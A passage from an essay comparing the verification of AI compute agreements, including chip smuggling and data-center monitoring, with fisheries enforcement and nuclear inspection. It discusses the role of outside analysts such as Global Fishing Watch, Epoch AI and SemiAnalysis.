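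Fishing is also a useful comparison because many private actors break its rules for money. Nuclear inspectors deal mostly with governments, whereas fisheries officers deal with thousands of owners, some of whom hide behind shell companies or change flags. Chip smuggling has more in common with illegal fishing than with a weapons program. A company might give up a banned training run to keep its supply of chips, much as a ship owner may obey the rules to keep access to ports. A government that expected a military advantage might accept much greater losses, so the nuclear record is the better guide to that case.

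Fisheries monitoring also relies much more on outsiders than nuclear inspection does. Nuclear inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and other countries often can't check that evidence. Global Fishing Watch publishes its findings, and Epoch AI does something similar for data centers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many others lack. SemiAnalysis, a research company, tracks data centers with satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

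Public evidence would be valuable to countries that distrust both American and Chinese intelligence. But independent analysts have no right to enter a building, and if they publish their methods, owners may learn what to disguise.
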